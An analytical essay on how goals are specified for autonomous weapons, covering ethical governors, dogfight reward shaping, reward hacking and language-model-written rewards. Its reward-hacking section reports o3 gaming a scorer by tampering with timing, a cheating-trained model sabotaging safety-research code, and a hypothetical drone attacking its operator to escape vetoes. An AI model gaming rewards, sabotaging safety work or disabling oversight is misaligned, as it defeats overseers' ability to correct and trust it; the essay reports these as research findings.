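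The prototype ran in a robot simulator, where a logic program applied the rules. It showed that software can apply coded prohibitions to a proposed attack, but the design assumes that the robot can reliably identify its targets. Under its rules, the robot must treat a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and ask friendly forces to take the person prisoner. In the case of the armoured carrier, the robot could apply this rule only if something first reported that a wounded soldier was inside. People would also have to supply values for the target's military importance and the damage it justifies, which critics say nobody can fix in advance.

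The veto was not necessarily final. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises on responsibility, and discusses letting operators override the system. Hyman, a technology journalist, reports that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback" from the defence department.

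Sparrow objects that ethics is not a list of rules with a fixed order of priority. Even the theories that philosophers have written down take judgment to apply. Sparrow also rejects the idea that a robot could call a person in hard cases, because recognising a hard case would take as much moral understanding as resolving it. This second objection goes too far, since a junior doctor can often tell that a case needs a specialist without knowing the treatment. The greater danger is that a robot gets a case wrong but reports high confidence, and so does not call anyone.

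Arkin makes the larger claim that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers in battle and treat us more humanely than we treat each other. Sparrow summarises the reasons: a robot can take more risk to confirm a target, may have better sensors, combines information quickly, and feels no fear or anger. The first reason is probably the strongest. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unclear figure in a doorway to stay alive, whereas an army could program a robot to wait, even if the robot might be destroyed. But whether the robot waits depends on how much its owners value it.

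### Measuring military values

The ASIMOV programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, which are developing software to generate many variations of a scenario. In the armoured carrier example, the software might vary whether the casualty is visible, whether the carrier is still firing, and how many civilians are nearby.

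The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible." The announcement sets out plans and reports no findings. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month, two-phase programme.

If ASIMOV succeeds, it will weaken one version of the argument against advance specification. People often test judgment that they cannot reduce to rules, as examiners do when they assess surgeons. A weapon might similarly pass tests in a wide range of scenarios without anyone having written a complete rule for them. But the people who write the test must decide which answers are right, and a key value in ASIMOV is following the commander's intent, which could be mistaken.

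Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. Its main example is medical triage, where a medic must choose whom to treat first. The programme tries to measure how trusted people make such choices and to build software that chooses similarly. This avoids the need to agree on one right answer, but somebody must still choose whom the software should resemble. A method that works for triage might not work for targeting, since a medic is trying to save every patient.

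### A human mistake

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the twentieth hour of a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was close, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

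Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but not make them, at least in close ground combat. Soldiers there must work out whether a child by the road is playing, hiding or laying a bomb, and Ramos thinks software that compares patterns cannot do this. Yet in the story, an experienced leader with good troops and several reports that agreed misjudged the situation. Ramos accepts that a system able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The episode is better evidence for keeping a person accountable for the decision than for the quality of human judgment. It is also a single case, so it cannot show how often soldiers get such decisions right.

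*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* offers a way to defend human judgment without claiming that it is especially good or that soldiers are virtuous. The laws of war were made for people, with their abilities and limits, so critics can doubt that machines fit them.

Arkin and Sparrow disagree about the standard a weapon should meet. Arkin would compare it with real soldiers, and cites the poor conduct of some US troops in Iraq. Sparrow replies that an army cannot excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. He argues that we expect soldiers never to kill civilians in these ways because they are able to avoid it, even if many fail to.

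Sparrow's standard covers deliberate and negligent attacks, but Ramos's order seems to have been an honest mistake. No army expects its soldiers to avoid all such mistakes, so it would be odd to demand this of a machine. Releasing the weapon could still be negligent, and its error rate compared with that of soldiers is surely relevant to whether it was. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine that makes fewer mistakes on average may still make some that a person would easily catch, such as confusing a turtle with a rifle. This supports having a person check the machine, if that person has time to do it properly.

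### Whether a capable machine should decide

If a future weapon recognised the wounded soldier, weighed the circumstances sensibly and made fewer mistakes than Ramos's platoon, the claim that nobody can specify such judgments in advance would no longer be a reason to stop the weapon from making them. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) argues that armies would then be obliged to use machines for targeting, though it calls proof of their superiority "a very high bar".

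The argument from dignity would be unaffected, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes. It would still count against using the weapon on people, but much less against using it on incoming missiles. A ban based on dignity could therefore lead to more deaths if soldiers made more mistakes than the machines would have.

Civilians might prefer autonomous weapons. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas favoured drone strikes because army offensives were much more destructive. He replies that consent means little when the only alternative is a worse attack. That is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission. But if an attack will happen either way, their preference is still evidence about which kind would harm them less. A defender of the ban would have to explain why the dignity of the people targeted should outweigh that preference.

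## Can a military goal be captured in a reward function?

Winning a duel between two fighter aircraft should be one of the easier military goals to write down, because there are no bystanders and the winner is clear. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, eight teams trained software to fly simulated F-16s against one another. Even for this simple goal, people had to add a good deal before software could learn to "win the fight".

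### A scoring rule for a dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in the trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and its scoring rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. The reward supplied with the simulator counted only the damage an aircraft dealt, with no deduction for damage taken and no credit for getting closer to the opponent.

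Engineers call such a reward sparse. A policy that starts by flying roughly at random will almost never get its opponent into the cone, so the training algorithm has few successes to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for steps that people think lead to the goal. They drew on fighter pilots' knowledge to reward the software for pointing at the opponent and for approaching from behind, and to penalise it for flying too low or letting the opponent get into a firing position.

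The team trained several policies with different rewards, plus one that switched among them during a fight. The rewards for two of these, the "conservative shooter" and the "aggressive shooter", differed mainly in a few numbers. The conservative policy's reward multiplier for a firing position was 3 at every distance, while the aggressive policy's was 4 at 1,000 feet and fell to 2 at 2,900 feet. The aggressive policy learned to take the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counter-attack. A squadron commander might have views on how much risk a pilot should take for a better shot, but here engineers decided this by choosing a multiplier.

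A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the team kept changing the rewards in response. Adding penalties probably helped. One late version of the switching policy, whose reward counted only the two sides' firing positions, won 91 more fights than it lost in 300 tests. Two later versions, which were also penalized for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The team also changed the starting positions used in training, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

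Lockheed Martin's software beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the contest. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the winner, a small company called Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final and also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. They caution that the software had perfect information about its opponent, which no real aircraft would have.

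DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, also warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour and can keep the software from finding a better solution than its designers had in mind. Their laboratory relied instead on a series of tasks that began easy and gradually approached the real fight. This reduces the need for extra rewards, but somebody still has to design the series.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

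The software that won in 2020 had learned to beat an opponent, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained it to stay within the limits that prevent damage to the jet or to follow pilots' combat training rules.

These omissions began to matter in December 2022, when developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (Overt Defense, 2024) reports that engineers had added rules about the aircraft's structural limits shortly before the live tests. The team also wrote safety algorithms and sometimes revised the flight software within a day, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical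 software, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The results are classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which also reports that the software learned from "billions" of simulations rather than from records of pilots' fights. People still chose the conditions and the rules of engagement in those simulations.

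The teams that trained the software had little say over its objective. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the programme fixed their task, training method, inputs and controls. The programme took hundreds of specialists years of work and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Search. The software also received its opponent's position and movements directly, rather than working them out from sensor readings.

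In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). An intercept here meant flying into a suitable position, so the tests did not cover the decision to fire. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel flights in which the test team tried out stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. A new radar is due next and should allow more complex scenarios, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). People will have to decide again what the aircraft should achieve and what it must avoid in those scenarios.

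### What a kill is worth

Researchers have published many reward functions for simulated air combat, usually to compare training algorithms. The numbers in them still express value judgments.

*Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) gives an aircraft 200 points for shooting down an enemy and deducts 200 for being shot down or crashing. Leaving aside some smaller rewards, one loss cancels one kill, so a fight to the finish is worth starting whenever the chance of winning is better than even. If the penalty for being shot down were 600 points, the aircraft would need a better than 75% chance, by the same calculation as for the imaginary ship's engagement threshold. An air force with cheap drones might accept even odds, but one with few aircraft and pilots would not.

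An aircraft can also earn smaller rewards at each step for pointing at its enemy and staying within range. In the armed scenarios, average scores reached about 1,090. Each kill earns 200 points and there are at most two enemy aircraft, so kills alone can hardly account for a score that high, and most of the rest presumably came from good positioning. A reader therefore can't tell from a high score how many enemies the aircraft shot down.

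In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) use a reward of 1,000 points for victory and −1,000 for defeat. They add a reward of up to 1 per step for a good position, and a penalty of up to 1 per step when an enemy missile is close. The total is the sum of these, weighted 0.3 for the result, 0.4 for position and 0.3 for the missile threat. Li and colleagues say they chose these weights "empirically".

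The three weights are almost equal, but the quantities they multiply differ greatly in size. A victory adds 300 points, while a perfect position adds at most 0.4 per step, so the aircraft would have to hold that position for 750 steps to earn as much as it would by winning. The discount factor *γ* can make holding position worth more than winning. With *γ* at 0.99, the value Pope and colleagues used, a victory 500 steps away is worth only about 2 points now, whereas holding a perfect position until then is worth about 40. Someone who looked only at the weights could easily misjudge which aim matters most in training.

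Neither reward function accounts for anyone outside the fight, so an airliner crossing the area or a village below would not change the score. Neither deducts points for attacking an enemy who is trying to leave or surrender. Li and colleagues' software receives the number of missiles it has left, but firing one does not lower its score. Their result term gives the same 1,000 points for a victory whether or not the winning side lost an aircraft.

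These omissions are understandable in tests of algorithms, and neither paper proposes its reward for use in a real weapon. But adding a penalty for hitting an airliner would not be enough to fix them, because software trained in a simulation without airliners would never incur the penalty and so could not learn from it. The designers would first have to add airliners to the simulation and decide how they behave.

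### Combining several aims

Most military tasks have several conflicting aims. Engineers commonly combine them in a weighted sum, pursue one aim while keeping an unwanted effect below a hard limit, or rank the aims in strict order of priority.

Suppose the imaginary ship's engineers have trained three versions of the program that assigns interceptors, and run each through 1,000 simulated raids.

| Version | Missiles let through | Shots at civilian aircraft |
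|---|---|---|
| Eager | 10 | 6 |
| Steady | 40 | 2 |
| Cautious | 100 | 0 |

In a weighted sum, each missile let through counts as 1 and each wrongful shot as *W*, and the best version has the lowest total. With the engineers' *W* of 10, the totals are 70 for Eager, 60 for Steady and 100 for Cautious, so they would choose Steady. If they lower *W* to 5, the totals become 40, 50 and 100, and they would choose Eager. That change triples the number of shots at civilian aircraft. Steady is the best choice for any *W* between 7.5 and 30, and Cautious is the best above 30. Somebody has to set a weight like *W* for every aim in the sum.

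With a hard limit, the engineers would choose the version that lets the fewest missiles through while firing on no more than a set number of civilian aircraft. They would choose Steady if the limit were two and Cautious if it were one. Somebody must set the limit, decide whether it applies to each raid or to an average across raids, and say what to do if no version meets it. An average can stay within the limit even if one raid far exceeds it. The limit still implies a trade-off between wrongful shots and missiles let through. Moving from Steady to Cautious avoids two wrongful shots but lets 60 more missiles through, or 30 for each shot avoided. An officer who sets the limit at zero accepts that trade-off, perhaps without calculating it.

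In a strict order of priority, the second aim matters only when versions tie on the first. Cautious wins if avoiding wrongful shots comes first, even if it let 1,000 missiles through, while Eager wins if stopping missiles comes first. Somebody must choose the order and decide how close two results must be to count as a tie. A strict order seems to suit a prohibition, such as the rule against attacking the wounded. But almost any use of force carries some risk of a mistake, so a program that put avoiding all such risk first might never fire. Somebody must therefore also decide what level of risk to ignore.

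A weighted sum can also rule out some compromises. If Steady had let through 60 missiles and fired on three civilian aircraft, it would not be the best choice at any value of *W*, because Eager would beat it whenever *W* was below about 16.7 and Cautious would beat it whenever *W* was above about 13.3. A hard limit of three wrongful shots would still select it. The engineers' choice between a weighted sum and a hard limit can therefore determine which system is chosen before anyone has discussed what the weight or the limit should be.

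The names of these methods can be misleading. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, Fu and Yang (2026) simulate an unarmed reconnaissance drone that must reach its target quickly without being detected. They describe the edge of the mission area as a constraint, but the drone only loses points for crossing it. Software trained this way could learn to leave the area whenever doing so earned more points. A commander who heard that the drone was "constrained" to a sector might reasonably expect a stricter limit.

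Fu and Yang also divide the drone's work among three programs. One is trained for speed and ignores threats, one balances speed with safety, and the third is trained mainly to escape. At each moment, the drone takes the action whose rating is furthest above the average for the program that rated it. Fu and Yang present this as a way to avoid hard-coded rules. But each program's ratings are based on the points in its own reward, so larger penalties in the escape program's reward would probably give it control more often. The trade-off between speed and survival therefore depends partly on the relative scale of the three rewards.

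In 50 simulated runs, the drone using the combination reached its target 88% of the time and was exposed to the enemy an average of 0.24 times per run. With a standard single-policy program, the figures were 64% and 1.56. Because the combination was better on both measures, nobody had to decide how many exposures a higher success rate was worth. A designer would have to make that kind of decision if the next version were faster but easier to detect.

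### Reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while failing to achieve what it stood for. For example, a military staff that wants to weaken an enemy might count destroyed vehicles, and software trained to maximize that count could learn to hit abandoned trucks.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives an exact definition of when a proxy reward can be hacked. It compares the proxy with the true reward, which measures what people want. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy score but lower the average true score. It is unhackable if no switch that improves the proxy score ever makes the true result worse.

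"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that unhackable proxies are extremely rare when software can choose from all possible policies, including those that act partly at random. Unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score, the two must rank all policies identically. A policy's average score depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so if two such rewards rank any policies differently, some change in those frequencies will raise one score and lower the other.

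The result assumes that the true goal can be written as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also depends on the range of policies available. If the software can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are always some imperfect proxies that are unhackable.

The imaginary ship shows the difference. Suppose the right weight for a wrongful shot is 10, but the engineers wrote 8. Both weights rank Steady first, Eager second and Cautious third, so the mistake does no harm as long as these are the only options. Now suppose the ship's software picks a version at random for each raid, using Steady 90% of the time and Cautious 10%.

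| Policy | Loss with the right weight of 10 | Loss with the mistaken weight of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 70 | 58 |
| Random mix of Steady and Cautious | 64 | 60.4 |

Switching from the mix to Eager would improve the score that the engineers wrote while making the real result worse.

The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training will end with a bad one. In this example Steady is still the best policy under both weights, so a program that found the best possible score would do no harm. An imperfect proxy may therefore be unsafe to optimise fully, but it won't necessarily lead to disaster. People have to examine both the proxy and the policy that training produced from it.

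Experiments with language models show that capable software does exploit such gaps. In June 2025 the research organisation METR reported that it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program for a calculation. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that this might be because o3 could see the full scoring code in the first set.

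In a study Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. The study tested language models rather than weapons, and a small program that only assigns interceptors may not generalise this way. But the finding suggests that in weapons built on large models, a flawed reward could affect behaviour well beyond the task it was meant to teach.

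### The drone that "killed its operator"

The events in the best-known military story about reward hacking never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. A human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

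Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, but that he considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way, even in a simulator.

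The thought experiment illustrates a real flaw in the objective. The drone earns points for destroying missiles and none for obeying its operator, so every veto reduces the points it can earn. Penalising an attack on the operator blocks one way of avoiding vetoes but leaves the incentive to avoid them. Rewarding the drone for each veto it obeys could create the opposite problem, since it might learn to propose bad attacks to collect the reward.

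The story also requires an unusual simulation. The drone could learn to attack its operator only if the designers had included the operator as something it could hit, and had made the vetoes stop once the operator was hit. It would also have to try such an attack during training. The 2020 dogfight simulator had nothing like this. A more capable system might work out the same plan without having tried it, so the story is more relevant to weapons that can reason about their situation than to the programs that flew in 2020.

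### What the formula leaves to its author

Writing a goal as a formula makes some disagreements easier to find and settle, because people can question a number more precisely than an order to "take due care". Engineers can also change a weight, run the same raids again and show a commander how many more missiles get through.

Whoever writes the reward function still has to decide which outcomes to count, how to trade them off, and what environment the software will train in. The score can't show whether these decisions were good, because it measures only what the writer chose to include. Lockheed Martin's team had win rates, but it also asked people with military experience to watch the fights and say whether the flying made sense. The engineers used those judgments, which were not part of the reward function, to decide how to rewrite it.

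## Can machines write or revise their own objectives?

Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote and revised their dogfight rewards by hand. Language models can now do much of this work, which challenges Goldfarb and Lindsay's assumption that only people can supply payoffs. But writing an objective involves several tasks, and machines have progressed much further on some than on others.

### From means to final goals

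| What the machine does | Example on the imaginary ship |
|---|---|
| Finds means to a given goal | Learns which interceptor to fire at which track |
| Sets sub-goals | Decides to keep two interceptors for a second wave |
| Writes the reward from a description in words | Turns "protect the ship and spare civilian aircraft" into points |
| Chooses final goals | Decides whether the ship is worth protecting |

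van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe a similar scale for robots. A robot that sets its own sub-goals still relies on rules of thumb from its designers, but if these are general enough, they leave open which sub-goals it will set. Some experimental robots have a looser task, which is to learn as much as possible. They get rewards for novelty, surprise or improving a skill, and discover goals of their own along the way. van Lier and colleagues think this is remote from most practical robotics, where people want a machine for a particular purpose. They leave the choice of final goals aside as a mark of full autonomy. Sparrow's bomber would belong in that row, but it is imaginary.

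Only the third row concerns payoffs, because a reward function contains the rates at which a machine trades one aim for another. A machine that writes the reward function may therefore set those rates too.

### How a language model writes a reward

The best-known method is *Eureka* (2023), developed at the chip company NVIDIA. People give it a description of the task, the code of a simulated environment and a success measure. It then repeats four steps:

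1. A language model writes a batch of reward functions as computer code.
2. A training program uses each one to train a policy.
3. The success measure gives each trained policy a score.
4. The system summarises in words how training went with the best reward in that batch, including how each part of the reward changed, and adds this to the language model's instructions for the next batch.

After a set number of rounds, the system returns the reward whose policy scored highest in any round. *Eureka* reports that these rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks across 29 simulated environments.

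That result shows that a language model can be good at reward shaping, the work that took Lockheed Martin's team so many revisions. It doesn't show that the model can decide what counts as success, because people had already written the measure used to compare the rewards.

The success measure can also override what the language model writes. Suppose the model drafts three rewards for the ship's program, each with a penalty for shooting at civilian aircraft, and they produce the Eager, Steady and Cautious versions described earlier. If the success measure counts only missiles stopped, the system will still keep the reward that produced Eager, the version that fired on six civilian aircraft.

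### What people still supplied

Later systems need less human input. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka can't define good performance on its own. Their system, LEARN-Opt, needs only a written description of the machine and its task. Language models then write the reward functions, devise the measures of success, rank the results and select the best. They report that LEARN-Opt performed as well as Eureka or better, but the average reward function it produced failed, so it had to be run several times to find a good one. Choosing among the candidates was therefore a large part of the work, and the language models did that too.

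A system can still earn a high score for the wrong behaviour. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot dog that is told to trot but learns to pull itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs. It earns a high reward because it moves forward. In the paper's system, a second model reviews videos of the trained robot and describes what looks wrong, and the system uses these comments to revise the reward. Pilots reviewed recordings for Lockheed Martin in a similar way, but here a machine does the reviewing and also selects the final version.

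Human judges preferred the system's results to those of earlier methods in 51–63% of direct comparisons, so at the lower end its advantage was tiny. The rankings also depended heavily on the measure used, so somebody has to decide which measure to trust. For the trot, one earlier method got 4.61 out of 5 from a video model but only 9.8% on a measure calculated from the simulator's records. That measure multiplies together survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so one low component can sharply reduce the total. For a crab-like walk, the new system had the best video rating, but an earlier method scored higher on correct foot contacts, at 65% against 48%.

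*Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to civilian drones. A simulated drone is trained to collect data from ten sensors in a 300-metre square using as little energy as possible. The hand-written reward counted energy use and penalties. OpenAI's model GPT-4o added a term for staying near the centre of the sensors, and the drone then used up to 7.2% less energy. The new term is a sensible proxy here because it shortens flights. Before training, automatic checks confirmed that the model had replied, its output was in the right format and the reward function returned the right type of value, but a reward with a badly chosen aim could pass all of them.

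*Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a drone that answers questions about images that people on the ground send it. A language model writes and refines the reward before the flight. The researchers chose to minimise the delay of the worst-served user, because minimising the average delay might have given faster service overall but left one person waiting much longer. They had therefore settled a question of fairness before the model wrote any code. They also hope that a language model will uncover "latent optimization objectives". In a weapon that would be concerning, since nobody would have approved a hidden objective.

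| System | Task | Success measure | Choice of final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | People | People | Automatic, using the people's measure |
| Cardenoso and Caarls | People | Language models | Language models |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues | People | A video model, guided by the task description | Automatic comparison of the video model's findings |
| Cai and colleagues (energy-saving drone) | People | People | Automatic checks designed by people |

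People supplied the task in every case, but they no longer always supplied the measure of success or made the final choice. None of these tasks involved harm to anyone, so the language models never had to weigh a wrongful death against a military loss. A model could write down a number for that trade-off, but the experiments give no reason to trust it.

The method is also slow. *RF-Agent* (2026), a related system that searches through possible rewards as a chess program searches through moves, still needs repeated training runs, which take time and computing power. An armed force could use such a system more easily between operations than during a battle.

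### Learning the goal from what people do

A machine can also infer a reward from people's behaviour, without anyone writing a formula for what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward under which demonstrated behaviour would score well. In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of recordings, and the algorithm searches for a reward that gives the preferred ones higher scores.

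Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult because several goals can explain the same past choices but favour different ones in future. Suppose a navy always chooses Steady over Eager and Cautious. Steady is the best choice for any *W* between 7.5 and 30, so an algorithm given only this choice can't determine whether the navy considers a wrongful shot 10 or 20 times as bad as a missile let through. The two weights lead to different choices if a fourth version lets 55 missiles through and fires on one civilian aircraft. With a weight of 10, its total is 65 and Steady's is 60, so Steady is still better. With a weight of 20, its total is 75 and Steady's is 80, so the new version is better.

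Behaviour also depends on both what people value and what they believe. An officer who fires when the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 may think a wrongful shot is no more than four times as bad as a missed missile. Or the officer may think it is nine times as bad, but believe from experience that the classifier is too cautious and that the true probability is above 0.9. An algorithm that assumes the officer trusts the classifier would infer the first value even if the officer held the second. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the algorithm can't infer someone's judgment without knowing their prediction.

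Direct comparisons help, but they have to be hard ones. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B at

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards for the two recordings. If people choose A three times out of four, the difference in reward is about 1.1. But if everybody prefers a recording in which the ship spares an airliner to one in which it shoots the airliner down, the formula implies only that the difference is large. To learn the trade-off, the designers would have to ask questions such as whether one wrongful shot is worse than letting 15 missiles through, and officers might well disagree about the answer.

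Machines can now also supply the comparisons. Cardenoso and Caarls describe one system that turns a robot's movements into words and has a language model choose between them, and another that compares images with a written goal. Results can be erratic. Sadikoglu and colleagues adapted a method of this kind to rely only on a language model's preferences. The adapted method had the best foot-contact score of six methods on a spider-like creep but scored zero on the trot.

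### Weapons that keep learning

All the systems above finish learning before deployment, but a weapon could also keep learning afterward. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, describes the problem with this in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Developers can test a static system in known scenarios, and a commander can use the results to judge whether it is reliable enough. If a system updates itself with new data after testing, the results describe an earlier version.

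An update can change which objects a weapon attacks without changing the reward function or the engagement threshold. Suppose slowly climbing tracks near a port have always been airliners. During one month, an enemy sends 400 cheap drones along the same path as 100 airliners, and the crew labels all 500 tracks correctly. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a classifier that updates on these labels will learn that such a track is hostile 80% of the time. The next airliner would then score 0.8, which is above the captain's threshold of 0.7, so the weapon could fire on it. Even if the enemy stopped sending drones the following day, the classifier would still give airliners on that path a score of 0.8.

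In this example the enemy corrupted the data without breaking into a computer or falsifying a label. It could also do the reverse by making harmless objects resemble its weapons until the classifier learned to ignore both. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what such a system learns. A weapon that scored its own attacks might also record each mistaken attack as a success and become more confident about the next.

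There seems to be no public case of a fielded weapon that retrains itself in combat. Areej discusses a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their operators, found and attacked Russian soldiers, as well as the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia a month later. Both suggest that software selected targets, but Areej says neither involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data. Armed forces have good reason to keep such a feature secret, so the lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none exists.

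It is safer to collect data in the field, retrain the software at a base and test it again before installing it. This keeps a person between the new data and the weapon, though each new version may also require a fresh legal review. But when an enemy changes tactics every week, a force has reason to shorten the tests or let the weapon update itself. Areej would allow adaptive weapons only within clear limits on place and time, with continuous monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off.

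### Turning an order into a machine's task

The nearest military counterpart to machine-written rewards is software that turns a commander's words into instructions for drones. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator" of this kind. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which runs the contest with the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare, says the orchestrator would translate a commander's intent from speech, text or touch into actions by machines (DIU, 2026).

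An order to move a group of unmanned boats five kilometres east leaves little to interpret. A sample order in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) leaves more. It tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry it out, the software needs a definition of a threat. If the officer hasn't given one, it must come from a setting somebody else made earlier or from the software's own interpretation. In the second case, the software decides whom or what to treat as hostile as part of translating the order.

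Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, said commanders should be able to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for most of these, so software that fills in what an order leaves out may be doing part of the commander's job.

OpenAI's part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest shows an attempt to separate translating commands from making decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), at least two successful entries included the company's technology. People familiar with the plans said that it would only turn voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's involvement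 as cursory and said that two partners had chosen to use its open-source model. Some defence officials worried about generative AI turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. The contest's later stages include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so the software's work may move closer to the attack.

Other programmes already go beyond translation. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, in which AI agents will recommend courses of action under human supervision, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting. In a January experiment called Swarm Forge, four drones attacked three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leading drone would identify what needed to be hit, but the contractor,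 Auterion, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts could be true if the drone was only locating targets the operator had already chosen, but the video doesn't make that clear.

### Who checks the translation

Public documents describe what the orchestrator should do in much more detail than who will check its interpretation of an order. DIU wants the human, whom Donovan called "the ethical decision maker", to understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance also requires the software to show operators how well they can communicate with the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control", because the software may have to work while disconnected. These requirements are useful, but an operator could know that the link is down without knowing how the software has interpreted "threat".

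By November 2026 the contest had reached live testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators are judging whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can work with different vehicles. Neither criterion measures whether the software interprets the order correctly, although the evaluators may test that too. The Pentagon plans to publish results when the contest ends.

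Software can do some of the checking. Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator, a commercial system, verifies mission plans before it assigns roles to vehicles, according to NextGen Defense. Such a check could catch a plan that needs more fuel than a drone carries. It is less likely to catch a misunderstood order if the checker interprets the order the same way the planner did.

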